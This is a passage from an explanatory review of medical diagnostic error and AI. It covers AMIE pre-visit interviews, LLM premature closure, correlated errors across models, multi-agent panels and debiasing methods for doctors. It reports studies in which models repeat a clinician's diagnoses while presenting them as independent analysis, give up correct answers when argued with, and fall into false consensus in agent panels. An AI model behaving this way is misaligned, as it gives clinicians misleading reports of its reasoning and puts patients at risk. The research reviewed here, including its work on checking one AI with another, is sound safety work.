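More testing would help Ruth only if it included the right test, a scan for a clot. A chatbot given her heart failure and missed tablets may well recommend a BNP test and a chest X-ray, which her doctor ordered anyway. The trial counted whether a visit included a test, so it would have recorded those tests the same way as a clot scan.

### A history taken before the visit

A hospital can also bring an AI's questions and diagnoses into the visit openly, by having the AI interview patients and send the results to the doctor. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, using Google's AMIE system at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients with urgent but not emergency complaints chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their appointments. A physician watched each conversation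 live and could stop it if it became unsafe, but none needed to.

AMIE asked the patient about the complaint and chose further questions based on the diagnoses it was considering. It then summarised the answers for the patient to correct and suggested possible diagnoses. Before the visit, the researchers sent the doctor the transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses. A doctor who read them had no chance to form a view of the complaint before seeing AMIE's.

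Many doctors may not have read the material. Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits that took place, and in 16 of those surveys they said they hadn't had a chance to look at it. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75 percent of the time, and 57 percent of the time they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The survey didn't establish whether the changes were improvements.

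In interviews, doctors said the visit had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. Most liked the change and said patients arrived better prepared. But it also turns taking the history, when a doctor can most easily discover a forgotten operation, into a late review of the AI's version. Some of the supervising physicians warned of anchoring for this reason.

A good interview could also have prevented Ruth's misdiagnosis, and evaluators judged AMIE's questions about past illnesses inadequate in only two of the 98 cases. AMIE did describe one patient's past operation as upcoming, and the supervisor corrected the mistake. In a case like Ruth's, the same error would have removed the main clue to the embolism.

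#### How often AMIE was right

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its first choice was right in 56 percent. Three physicians established the final diagnosis by reading each patient's record eight weeks later. They didn't see AMIE's output, but the doctors who wrote the records had often read its suggestions. No test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. If a doctor adopted a wrong suggestion and nobody tested it, the study would have counted AMIE as correct.

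AMIE did somewhat better in those 52 cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed. The difference was not significant, and the untested complaints may have been easier. Independent evaluators also found no significant difference between the quality of AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the doctors'. They could not assess how the doctors would have done without AMIE, because the study had no comparison group.

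Brodeur and colleagues also examined how AMIE's working diagnoses changed during the conversations. When the final diagnosis was right, the working diagnosis had often been close from the first exchange and improved with further questions. Further questions didn't help when the final diagnosis was wrong, a pattern the researchers compare to premature closure in doctors. AMIE became more confident in both cases, so its confidence would not have helped a doctor tell them apart.

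A doctor who read the transcript without AMIE's list of diagnoses would have the facts AMIE had collected and could still form an independent view, although AMIE's choice of questions would have influenced it. This is close to what Ly and colleagues suggested for triage, that physicians see signs and symptoms before any diagnosis. The Boston doctors received the transcript and the diagnoses together, so the study can't show which of the two changed what they did.

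## Whether a second AI can catch the mistake

A hospital could have a second AI check an AI's work if it doubts that its doctors will catch the errors. The second AI can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. It may repeat an error because it has seen the first answer, learned from similar data, or received the same incomplete file.

### Models that answer too soon

A useful checker must recognise when a case lacks the facts needed for a diagnosis. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models for this ability: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since appeared.

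The researchers took 990 multiple-choice questions from US and African medical exam collections and removed the correct option from half of them. The models could decline to answer, but on average they picked a wrong option on about 70 percent of the altered questions. The researchers then used a safety prompt to instruct the models to decline unless they were highly confident, adding, "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." That lowered the average to about 48 percent. Grok 3 improved most but got fewer of the intact questions right, while the other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on them.

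A hospital would create a similar problem by asking a second AI whether Ruth Dobbs's breathlessness comes from heart failure, a chest infection or asthma. None of these is the right answer, but a model that usually picks from the options it is given will probably confirm one of them.

Handler and colleagues also used 861 health conversations from HealthBench, a dataset with marking criteria written by physicians. When a question was vague but sounded harmless, the models answered without asking for more information in 73 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model. When a vague question hinted at an emergency, they failed to urge appropriate care in 5 to 36 percent of cases. The table shows the share of premature answers on the US exam questions without a correct option and on all 861 conversations.

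| Model | Exam questions | With safety prompt | Conversations | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 28% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 38% |

The models apparently react to signs of danger more than to missing facts. If Ruth had asked a chatbot only about an aching calf, her question would have looked vague and harmless.

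The results for harmless-sounding questions depend on a strict definition, which counts any direct answer that doesn't seek clarification as premature closure. For example, Grok 3 answered a question about hand tremors with possible causes, interim advice and a recommendation to see a doctor, which many people would find reasonable. GPT-5.4 graded the main results, including its own answers, and scored best on the conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 graded them too, and its grades largely matched, but two AI graders may make the same mistakes.

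*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can answer too soon because it is overconfident in a wrong diagnosis, or because it favours giving a response even when its confidence is low. Overconfidence calls for better confidence estimates, while answering despite low confidence calls for training in when to ask or abstain. Handler's safety prompt prevented nearly a third of the wrong answers on the exam questions without adding any medical knowledge, so much of the problem there was probably a readiness to answer.

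### When the patient has two diseases

Ruth really does have heart failure. Her doctors' mistake was to let it explain everything, and AI models make similar mistakes.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of simulated patients with up to four diseases. A model plays the doctor and can ask 20 questions. None of six recent models, including GPT-5.6, named exactly the right set of diseases in more than 10 percent of these interviews.

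To find out why, the researchers created 195 patients who each had two equally severe diseases. The model interviewed each patient twice, and the opening complaint came from a different disease each time. GPT-5.6 found the disease behind the opening complaint about twice as often as the other one, and its most common final answer was that disease alone. Gemma-4, a Google model, showed the same pattern about half as strongly.

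The models had been instructed to keep investigating after finding one likely disease, and GPT-5.6 kept asking questions. In a related experiment, it used all 20 questions in 334 of 336 interviews. But when patients had two diseases, each of its questions yielded about half as much information about those diseases as a question from a simple decision tree. The tree had an advantage because it had learned from patients generated in the same way as the test patients. Still, the behaviour looks more like anchoring than premature closure, because GPT-5.6 continued its search but stayed close to where it began.

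When Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions after it would have stopped on its own, it mostly added wrong diagnoses. After 20 questions, its working list contained an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two diseases and 1.9 for patients with four.

The results suggest that if two AIs start from "short of breath, heart failure", both could easily miss the embolism, although these patients were synthetic and real ones may reveal more. A checker that started from the clear lungs on Ruth's X-ray might ask different questions, but the experiment didn't test that as a remedy.

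### When the AI sees the doctor's list

Everett and colleagues had noticed their program repeating physicians' diagnoses. Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured this on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They used 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 variants of eight models. Each variant diagnosed each case 20 times alone, 20 times after seeing an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times after seeing a misleading version of them. The researchers instructed it to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

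When the models worked alone, they shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 65.8 percent of runs. After they saw the expert's list, that share rose to 93.5 percent, and the share of runs with at least three next steps in common rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent.

The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, and seeing it made the models include that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. After seeing the misleading list, which omitted the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

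The average gain is larger than the loss, but it matters less to a doctor. If the correct diagnosis is already on the doctor's list, an AI that repeats it adds nothing, although it may help by ranking it first. All 21 variants did this more often after seeing the expert's list. A checker is most useful when the doctor has missed the diagnosis, but in those cases showing it the doctor's list did harm. The models also presented copied items as their own analysis.

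#### Reasoning, repetition and stated doubt

Some models were harder to mislead when they reasoned more before answering. The misleading list lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points without extended reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not consistently improve with more reasoning.

Repeated sampling also helped. Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that a model recommended in more than half of its 20 runs. Of the misleading steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, the models repeated an average of 32.1 percent in at least one run, but only 5.3 percent passed the filter. The filter kept 73.1 percent of the expert's helpful steps.

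That comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because a doctor who runs a model once would not see every bad suggestion that appears in any of 20 runs. This kind of filter also cannot remove an error that a model makes consistently. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6 percent of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs.

The simplest remedy was to add a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the misleading list, which restored the accuracy GPT-5 had lost. Adding the statement to an expert's list did not remove that list's benefit. A doctor who has settled on heart failure is unlikely to type such a sentence, but software could add it automatically. However, the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

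The researchers also tested how the models responded to argument. A scripted clinician argued for the right diagnosis if a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3, without extended reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
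| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so its agreement was nearly worthless as evidence. More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Lopez and colleagues therefore advise doctors to get an answer from an easily swayed model before sharing their own, and to treat a model that rarely changes its answer as a separate second opinion instead of debating with it.

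### Different models, similar mistakes

Hiding the first model's answer from the second prevents copying, but both models can still make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or basic architecture, and when they are more accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites that research's finding that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

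Suppose one AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a second AI is also wrong in half of those 100 (an invented share). If they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those 50 cases, they agree on 30 errors, and nothing alerts the doctor. If the second AI were wrong in 10 percent of cases whether or not the first was wrong, it would be wrong in only ten of the 100, and the two would agree on about six errors.

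In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 written radiology questions and also combined some of the models in groups of three. All three members of a group chose the same wrong answer on about 6 percent of questions, and a majority vote did no better than the group's best member. The most dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient.

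Asking the same model again would reveal few of these errors. Wind and colleagues scored a model's confidence from 0 to 100 by how consistently it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The average score was 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for dangerous ones. Adding information helped much more than adding models. When the questions came with a short explanation of the relevant evidence, average accuracy rose from 73.5 to 94.1 percent and dangerous errors fell from 12.0 to 2.6 percent. Clinicians wrote these explanations knowing the right answer, so a hospital could not expect as large a gain from ordinary records.

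Other studies also find little benefit from voting. In *From Small to Large* (2026), majority votes among models raised accuracy on medical benchmarks by at most 1.1 percentage points. The problem also appears outside medicine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in three models' forecasts, whereas human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

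A doctor may be a better check on an AI than another AI is. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which LLMs' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. It also gives an invented example of 1,000 cases in which clinicians are wrong in 95, an AI is wrong in 75, and both are wrong in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about seven cases.

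In that example, the clinicians and the AI are wrong on the same cases twice as often as they would be by chance, yet the AI is still right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinicians get wrong. Shared difficulty on this scale does relatively little harm. The larger danger is that the doctor or the AI abandons a correct judgement after seeing the other's.

### Panels of AI agents

Some developers have several AI agents discuss a case before answering, much as specialists do in a hospital conference. The agents may be separate models or one model playing different roles. If they agree, the answer looks more reliable, and one team has used answers from three models to build a warning signal for physicians. The value of this agreement depends on whether each agent answered before the discussion began.

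In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' votes before and after consultation. Three agents analysed each exam question separately and voted. A coordinator then summarised their analyses in a short report, which each agent read before voting again.

Consultation made the agents unanimous more often, but their agreement became a weaker sign that the answer was right. On US exam questions that ended in a unanimous vote, the final answer was right 81 to 94 percent of the time if the agents had also agreed at the start. If they had started split two to one, it was right only 58 to 63 percent of the time. A doctor who saw only the final vote could not tell these cases apart.

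The researchers also measured how well agreement identified wrong answers. Someone given one right and one wrong answer, each chosen at random, could guess that the one with less agreement is wrong and toss a coin for ties. That guess would be correct 62 to 69 percent of the time using the votes before consultation, and 54 to 57 percent using the votes afterwards, which is little better than chance. When one agent had the right answer and the other two shared a wrong one, the lone agent switched to the wrong answer in 59 to 72 percent of cases. Agreement also became less informative when the panel consisted of three different models.

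Suppose a hospital sends the 20 percent of questions with the least agreement to clinicians and accepts the AI's answer to the rest. For one of the models tested, 10.2 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong if the hospital used the votes from before consultation, and 15.5 percent if it used the later votes. The model got about 16.7 percent of all questions wrong, so using the later votes to choose which answers to accept was hardly better than choosing at random. Nguyen and colleagues tested fairly small models on exam questions that supplied all the facts, so the exact figures may not hold for newer systems or real patients.

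In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how six medical multi-agent systems reached their answers in 14,400 cases. In 98 percent of cases, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 29 percent, the system gave an answer extra weight because of the role of the agent that gave it, such as a named specialist. In 5 percent, a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority. An AI auditor made these classifications, and human experts rejected 48 of the 200 faults they checked, so the percentages are approximate.

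Discussion can still improve an answer in other ways. In *AI Consilium* (2026), reports written after several AI roles had discussed a case scored higher than the main role's first opinion on all five criteria compared. The biggest gains were in setting priorities, factual grounding and coherence. Another LLM, calibrated against physicians, did the scoring. But a better-organised report can still contain the wrong diagnosis, and may make that diagnosis more convincing.

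#### Ordering one agent to disagree

One way to resist easy agreement is to assign an agent to dissent, as Microsoft did with Dr. Challenger in MAI-DxO. Which errors the agent can catch depends on how its role is defined.

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) includes instructions for a devil's advocate that sees the clinical note and the panel's proposed diagnoses. It must challenge every diagnosis but can vote to remove one only if it has a specific counterargument from the note. In Ruth's case, it could cite her clear lungs as evidence against heart failure. But its task is to shorten the list, so it would not add the missing diagnosis of embolism.

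In *Dialectic-Med* (2026), the opponent agent turns the current diagnosis into a question about the medical image and searches the image for signs that the diagnosis is wrong. If it finds strong enough evidence, it presents an argument and another agent revises the diagnosis. This brings new evidence into the discussion, provided that the image contains the answer.

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a panel in which an "Independent Clinician" reviews the discussion, focusing on the first symptoms, their timing and whether the case is consistent. The system adopts a diagnosis as soon as most of the specialists agree, so the majority can outvote a lone objector who is right.

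An agent told to object will do so whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so its objection is not in itself a warning, as disagreement between agents that judged separately would be. The objection is useful only if the agent cites evidence that someone can check.

### What the checker gets to see

A second AI that reads the first AI's answer can check it for contradictions and invented facts, but it may adopt the answer's framing, as the models did in Lopez's experiment. A second AI that receives only the raw case avoids this, and a doctor or program can then compare the two answers.

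| What the second AI receives | What it still shares with the first | Ruth's embolism |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis and the reasons for it | The framing, the file and similar training | It must first overcome "heart failure" |
| An AI-written summary with no diagnosis | The summary's omissions and emphasis, and similar training | It may suspect a clot if the summary mentions her clear lungs |
| The original notes and test results | Gaps and labels in the record, and similar training | It may suspect a clot but won't know about the knee |
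| Ruth's answers to its own questions | Similar training | It can learn about the knee if it asks |

The term "raw case" can be misleading, because the original notes still begin with the nurse's "short of breath, heart failure", and a patient's first words may come from a chatbot.

Reviewing in a new session may also achieve little by itself. Song tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one AI, with 150 planted errors in total. Reviewing the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it, was not significantly better than reviewing it in the original session. Two new-session reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7 percent of the errors. When another developer's model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7 percent.

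The gain may have come from the other model's greater skill rather than its different origin, since two reviews by that model alone did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. All the reviewers saw the finished work, so the experiment didn't test a checker that solves the problem from scratch. Song also had to discard one set of reviews because their origin was uncertain.

Even complete separation does not make errors independent. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, probably because some inputs are harder for everyone.

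A checker that isn't an LLM may be less likely to share an LLM's mistakes. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a fixed rule that flags a diagnosis when the file lacks the laboratory results needed to support it. In a small test on fictional cases, the rule caught all three overconfident diagnoses by an LLM, including one that a human reviewer had missed, and raised no false alarms. Three errors are far too few to show how reliable the rule is, and the researchers had adjusted it before reporting these results.

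A similar rule could have helped Ruth by blocking sign-off for any breathless patient whose file didn't say whether they'd recently had surgery. It could do this even if nobody suspected an embolism, but whoever wrote the rule would have to include the question about surgery.

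## What debiasing measures achieve

Some measures against diagnostic bias train doctors in advance, some interrupt them while they are deciding, and others change how software presents its advice. Their results seem to depend less on timing than on whether they give doctors new information or only ask them to take more care with what they have. Few provide new information. A rule that blocks sign-off until somebody has asked Ruth Dobbs about recent surgery would do so, because it would add a missing fact to her file.

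For a long time, people proposed debiasing measures far more often than they tested them. A literature search in 2012 found 141 articles on preventing doctors' reasoning errors, and fewer than a third reported a test. Most of those tests involved students or doctors in training, working on artificial cases.

### Teaching doctors about bias

Courses on bias often teach *cognitive forcing strategies*, which are rules for situations where errors are likely. One rule is to look for a second diagnosis after finding the first. It is meant to prevent clinicians from ending a search as soon as they find something, a habit closely related to premature closure.

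In *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, an exploratory study without a control group, 56 senior medical students learned such rules during their emergency medicine rotation. Few of those tested two weeks later applied them. Depending on the type of case, 22 or 11 percent looked for a second diagnosis, significantly fewer than in a test right after the training. (Both figures are multiples of one-ninth, so perhaps only nine students took the later test.) In cases with only one disease, between 32 and 53 percent of the students' answers also included a second disease that wasn't there.

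Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues added a comparison group in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. Of 191 students, 145 attended a 90-minute seminar on the strategies and 46 did not. About three weeks later, 52 percent of the trained students and 48 percent of the others found a subtle second diagnosis. The researchers did not assign students at random, and with only 46 untrained students they could have missed a gain of ten percentage points or more, though they should have detected a large effect.

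Reviews of debiasing research reach different conclusions. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, named cognitive forcing as one of two strategies that consistently helped. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) found no strong evidence yet that pointing out error-prone situations and offering tools against bias reduces errors. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls the results mixed but tending to favour training "over a variety of outcome measures".

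That variety probably explains much of the disagreement. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* reports that courses on reasoning have made doctors more aware of biases but have largely failed to reduce their diagnostic errors. A resident who can define anchoring may still anchor on a triage note. This fits Norman's view that errors come from missing knowledge. A course on bias may help Ruth's doctor recognize that she could be anchoring on heart failure, but it doesn't teach her to ask about operations.

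Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI may have the same problem. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed its influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it was good or bad. Every student heard the lecture, so the experiment can't show whether the lecture prevented some of the harm.

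### Teaching what separates look-alike diseases

The "immunising" experiment taught facts about diseases and nothing about biases. Ninety-one residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals spent two hours on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case, they considered several diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each one, along with its expected findings that were absent. They then picked out the findings that best separate the diseases and compared their work with tables that four experts had filled in.

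A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of inflammatory bowel disease or hepatitis, followed by new cases that looked similar but had other causes. Residents who had practised on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on the look-alike cases, compared with 0.24 for those who had practised on the other group. They also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often. On cases that didn't resemble the earlier one, the two groups of residents did about equally well.

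Because everyone had done the same exercise, extra care or general practice in reasoning cannot easily explain the gap. The residents who resisted the bias had learned something specific to the diseases they were diagnosing. This specificity is the method's main drawback, since a hospital would have to repeat the exercise for breathlessness, chest pain and every other common complaint. The researchers doubt that the effect of a single session would last. They compare the exercise to a vaccine that needs several doses, and propose regular practice throughout a doctor's training.

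In Ruth's case, the relevant exercise would compare heart failure with pulmonary embolism, but a doctor who had practised it would still have to ask about the operation.

Knowledge training has reduced diagnostic errors in ordinary practice at least once. Before community doctors were taught to recognise bleeding around the brain in patients with sudden headaches, they got the diagnosis wrong in 12 percent of cases. Afterwards, the rate was about 3 percent, a fall of 77 percent. A comparison with the doctors' own earlier record can't exclude other causes, but the fall is large enough to take seriously.

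Software may make this kind of practice cheaper. In *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, 1,066 students at five North American medical schools worked through up to 20 simulated patients each, and a program scored every case to give them feedback. They misdiagnosed fewer patients as they practised. The study had no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the program.

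### Stopping to reflect

A doctor can also work through a similar table when diagnosing a real patient. In *guided reflection*, she writes down her first diagnosis, lists the evidence for and against it, does the same for some alternatives, and ranks them before deciding. This requires her to re-examine the facts she already has about the patient, without giving her new ones.

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, pooled the trials of guided reflection and found that it raised average performance by 0.38 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covered a broader range of tools for use during a diagnosis, in 29 studies with 2,732 participants. It found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.29) after excluding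 three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand. In one experiment with students, scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With that spread, the two effects would be about ten points and five points.

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, found no benefit from guided reflection. They gave 186 Irish medical students four cases. One group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The others filled in a reflection table with either two or six alternatives, although those asked for six listed only about three on average.

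| | First impression only | Two alternatives | Six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere in the table | | 70% | 72% |

The students who reflected often wrote down the correct diagnosis but chose another. They changed their first diagnosis in 70 cases, correcting 30 errors and abandoning a correct diagnosis in 40. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that reflection helped. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly suspect that students already reason slowly and analytically, so asking them to do so changes little. They also note that earlier studies found a benefit mainly in complex cases.

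Missing knowledge would also explain the result. A student who can name an embolism but doesn't know which findings point to it cannot choose well between embolism and heart failure, however long she reflects. Reflection should therefore help most when doctors know the distinguishing facts but haven't yet used them. The attending physician in the tuberculosis case may have been in this position.

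### Checklists and time-outs

An AHRQ brief on checklists distinguishes content checklists, which supply medical information, from process checklists, which only prompt careful thinking. A content checklist for a breathless patient might list possible causes. A process checklist includes questions such as "what else can it be?" and may require a *diagnostic time-out*, a pause to reconsider.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a process checklist called SLOW. Its four letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, look for what is lacking, consider the opposite, and think of the worst case. Students and doctors solved ten online cases designed to trigger biases. Those who used SLOW averaged 2.8 correct answers, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't. In the case about diagnostic momentum, four of 37 people with the checklist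 answered correctly, as did three of 37 without it.

The checklist didn't slow people down significantly, and some may have clicked through it. Only 76 of the 300 people who started gave usable answers, well short of the 168 the researchers wanted, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. In separate interviews, doctors who tried SLOW liked it and felt it helped. Some also made safer plans for patients they had misdiagnosed, which a count of correct answers would not show. A plan like that could save Ruth, since a doctor who writes "heart failure" but orders a scan to check for the worst case will find the clot.

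AHRQ also describes a direct comparison of two kinds of checklist by Shimizu and colleagues. In difficult cases, a list of possible diagnoses made medical students more accurate, but a general checklist with a time-out did not, even though it included the question "Did I obtain a complete medical history?" In easy cases, using a checklist made the students less accurate. Evidence for content checklists is also mixed. Several studies found that one for reading electrocardiograms reduced errors, but a later study by the same group found no significant benefit.

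#### When the right diagnosis isn't on the list

A list can help only if its content fits the patient. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of a list that leaves out the correct diagnosis. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who, like Ruth, were short of breath. Some students received an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in half of their cases. The researchers warned them that the correct diagnosis might be missing.

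| | Correct | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list or instructions | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Told to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| The same, with a list that included the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| The same, with a list that omitted it | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

Asking students to think of alternatives had little effect, but giving them a list that included the correct diagnosis helped a great deal. The drop in accuracy from 49 to 43 percent with an incomplete list could be due to chance. If both effects are real, a list would still improve accuracy on average if it included the correct diagnosis in more than about a fifth of cases. However, even the incomplete list raised students' confidence without improving their accuracy.

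Neither list changed how many tests the students chose or how relevant the tests were. There was little room for change because the students already viewed the results of 22 to 24 of the 30 available tests. An emergency doctor can't order nearly every test. A list that reminded her of embolism might lead her to ask a question she would otherwise have skipped, an opportunity the students didn't have in the experiment.

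It is still uncertain when checklists help. AHRQ reports that they seem to help more in difficult cases and perhaps more with novices, but the 2022 meta-analysis found no subgroup that clearly benefited more than others. Saving checklists for difficult cases would also require doctors to know which cases are difficult, and Ruth's case looked easy.

### Making the user commit first

Software can enforce a pause that a doctor might otherwise skip. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 members of the public and a simulated AI that recommended healthier ingredients for meals. One version made users decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, and others made them wait for it or ask for it. Users relied less on wrong advice with these versions than when the recommendation and an explanation appeared immediately, but they gave the lowest ratings to the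 versions that reduced this reliance most.

The experiment helped bring the term "cognitive forcing" from medical teaching into the design of AI systems. Making users answer first adds no information about the patient, but it preserves their own opinion for comparison. In Fogliato's later study, veterinary radiologists hardly ever changed an answer once they had given it, which shows that preserving the first opinion can achieve little.

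### How the AI explains its answer

An AI can also present its reasons in a form that is easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared three formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026). They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

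| What radiologists saw | AI's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI's first diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. It beat the list of five diagnoses by 9.7 points, although doctors are taught to write such lists to avoid premature closure. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses. The list also doesn't explain why the AI ranks one diagnosis above the others. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists can compare the steps with the scan.

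The Berlin students' list was alphabetical and recommended nothing, whereas GPT-4 ranked the diagnoses it gave these radiologists and labelled one the best fit. Radiologists who saw a ranked list may have treated the top diagnosis as a recommendation and the other four as runners-up.

The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' preferred explanation, that seeing the AI's reasoning helps doctors detect its errors. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed it about as often whether it gave step-by-step reasoning or hardly any explanation. They followed correct answers somewhat more often when the AI gave its reasoning. The AI also gave more correct answers when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists in that group received better advice.

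Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead in a statistical model that accounted for whether each answer and explanation was correct. But when they kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. Radiologists then scored 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 percent with the list and 89.6 percent with little explanation, compared with 77.6 percent without AI. For scores to be that high, the AI must have been right in nearly all the remaining cases, so this comparison provides little evidence about what happens when it is wrong.

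The figures on wrong answers are also fragile because the AI made only four to seven errors per format, and not on the same cases. Radiologists may have made some of the errors in the list even without the AI, but the study counted any match with the AI's diagnosis as following it. A fairer test would plant the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats.

### A traffic light from three models

In June 2026, Qazi's team reported the results of a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The team had deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations. One of the two groups of physicians also saw a new display.

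The display had two parts. At the top, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that came a percentage and a coloured light for the case at hand. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

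- *Red* meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- *Orange* meant that it was above that level but below 100 percent.
- *Green* required an average of 100 percent, and a general safety warning stayed on the screen even then.

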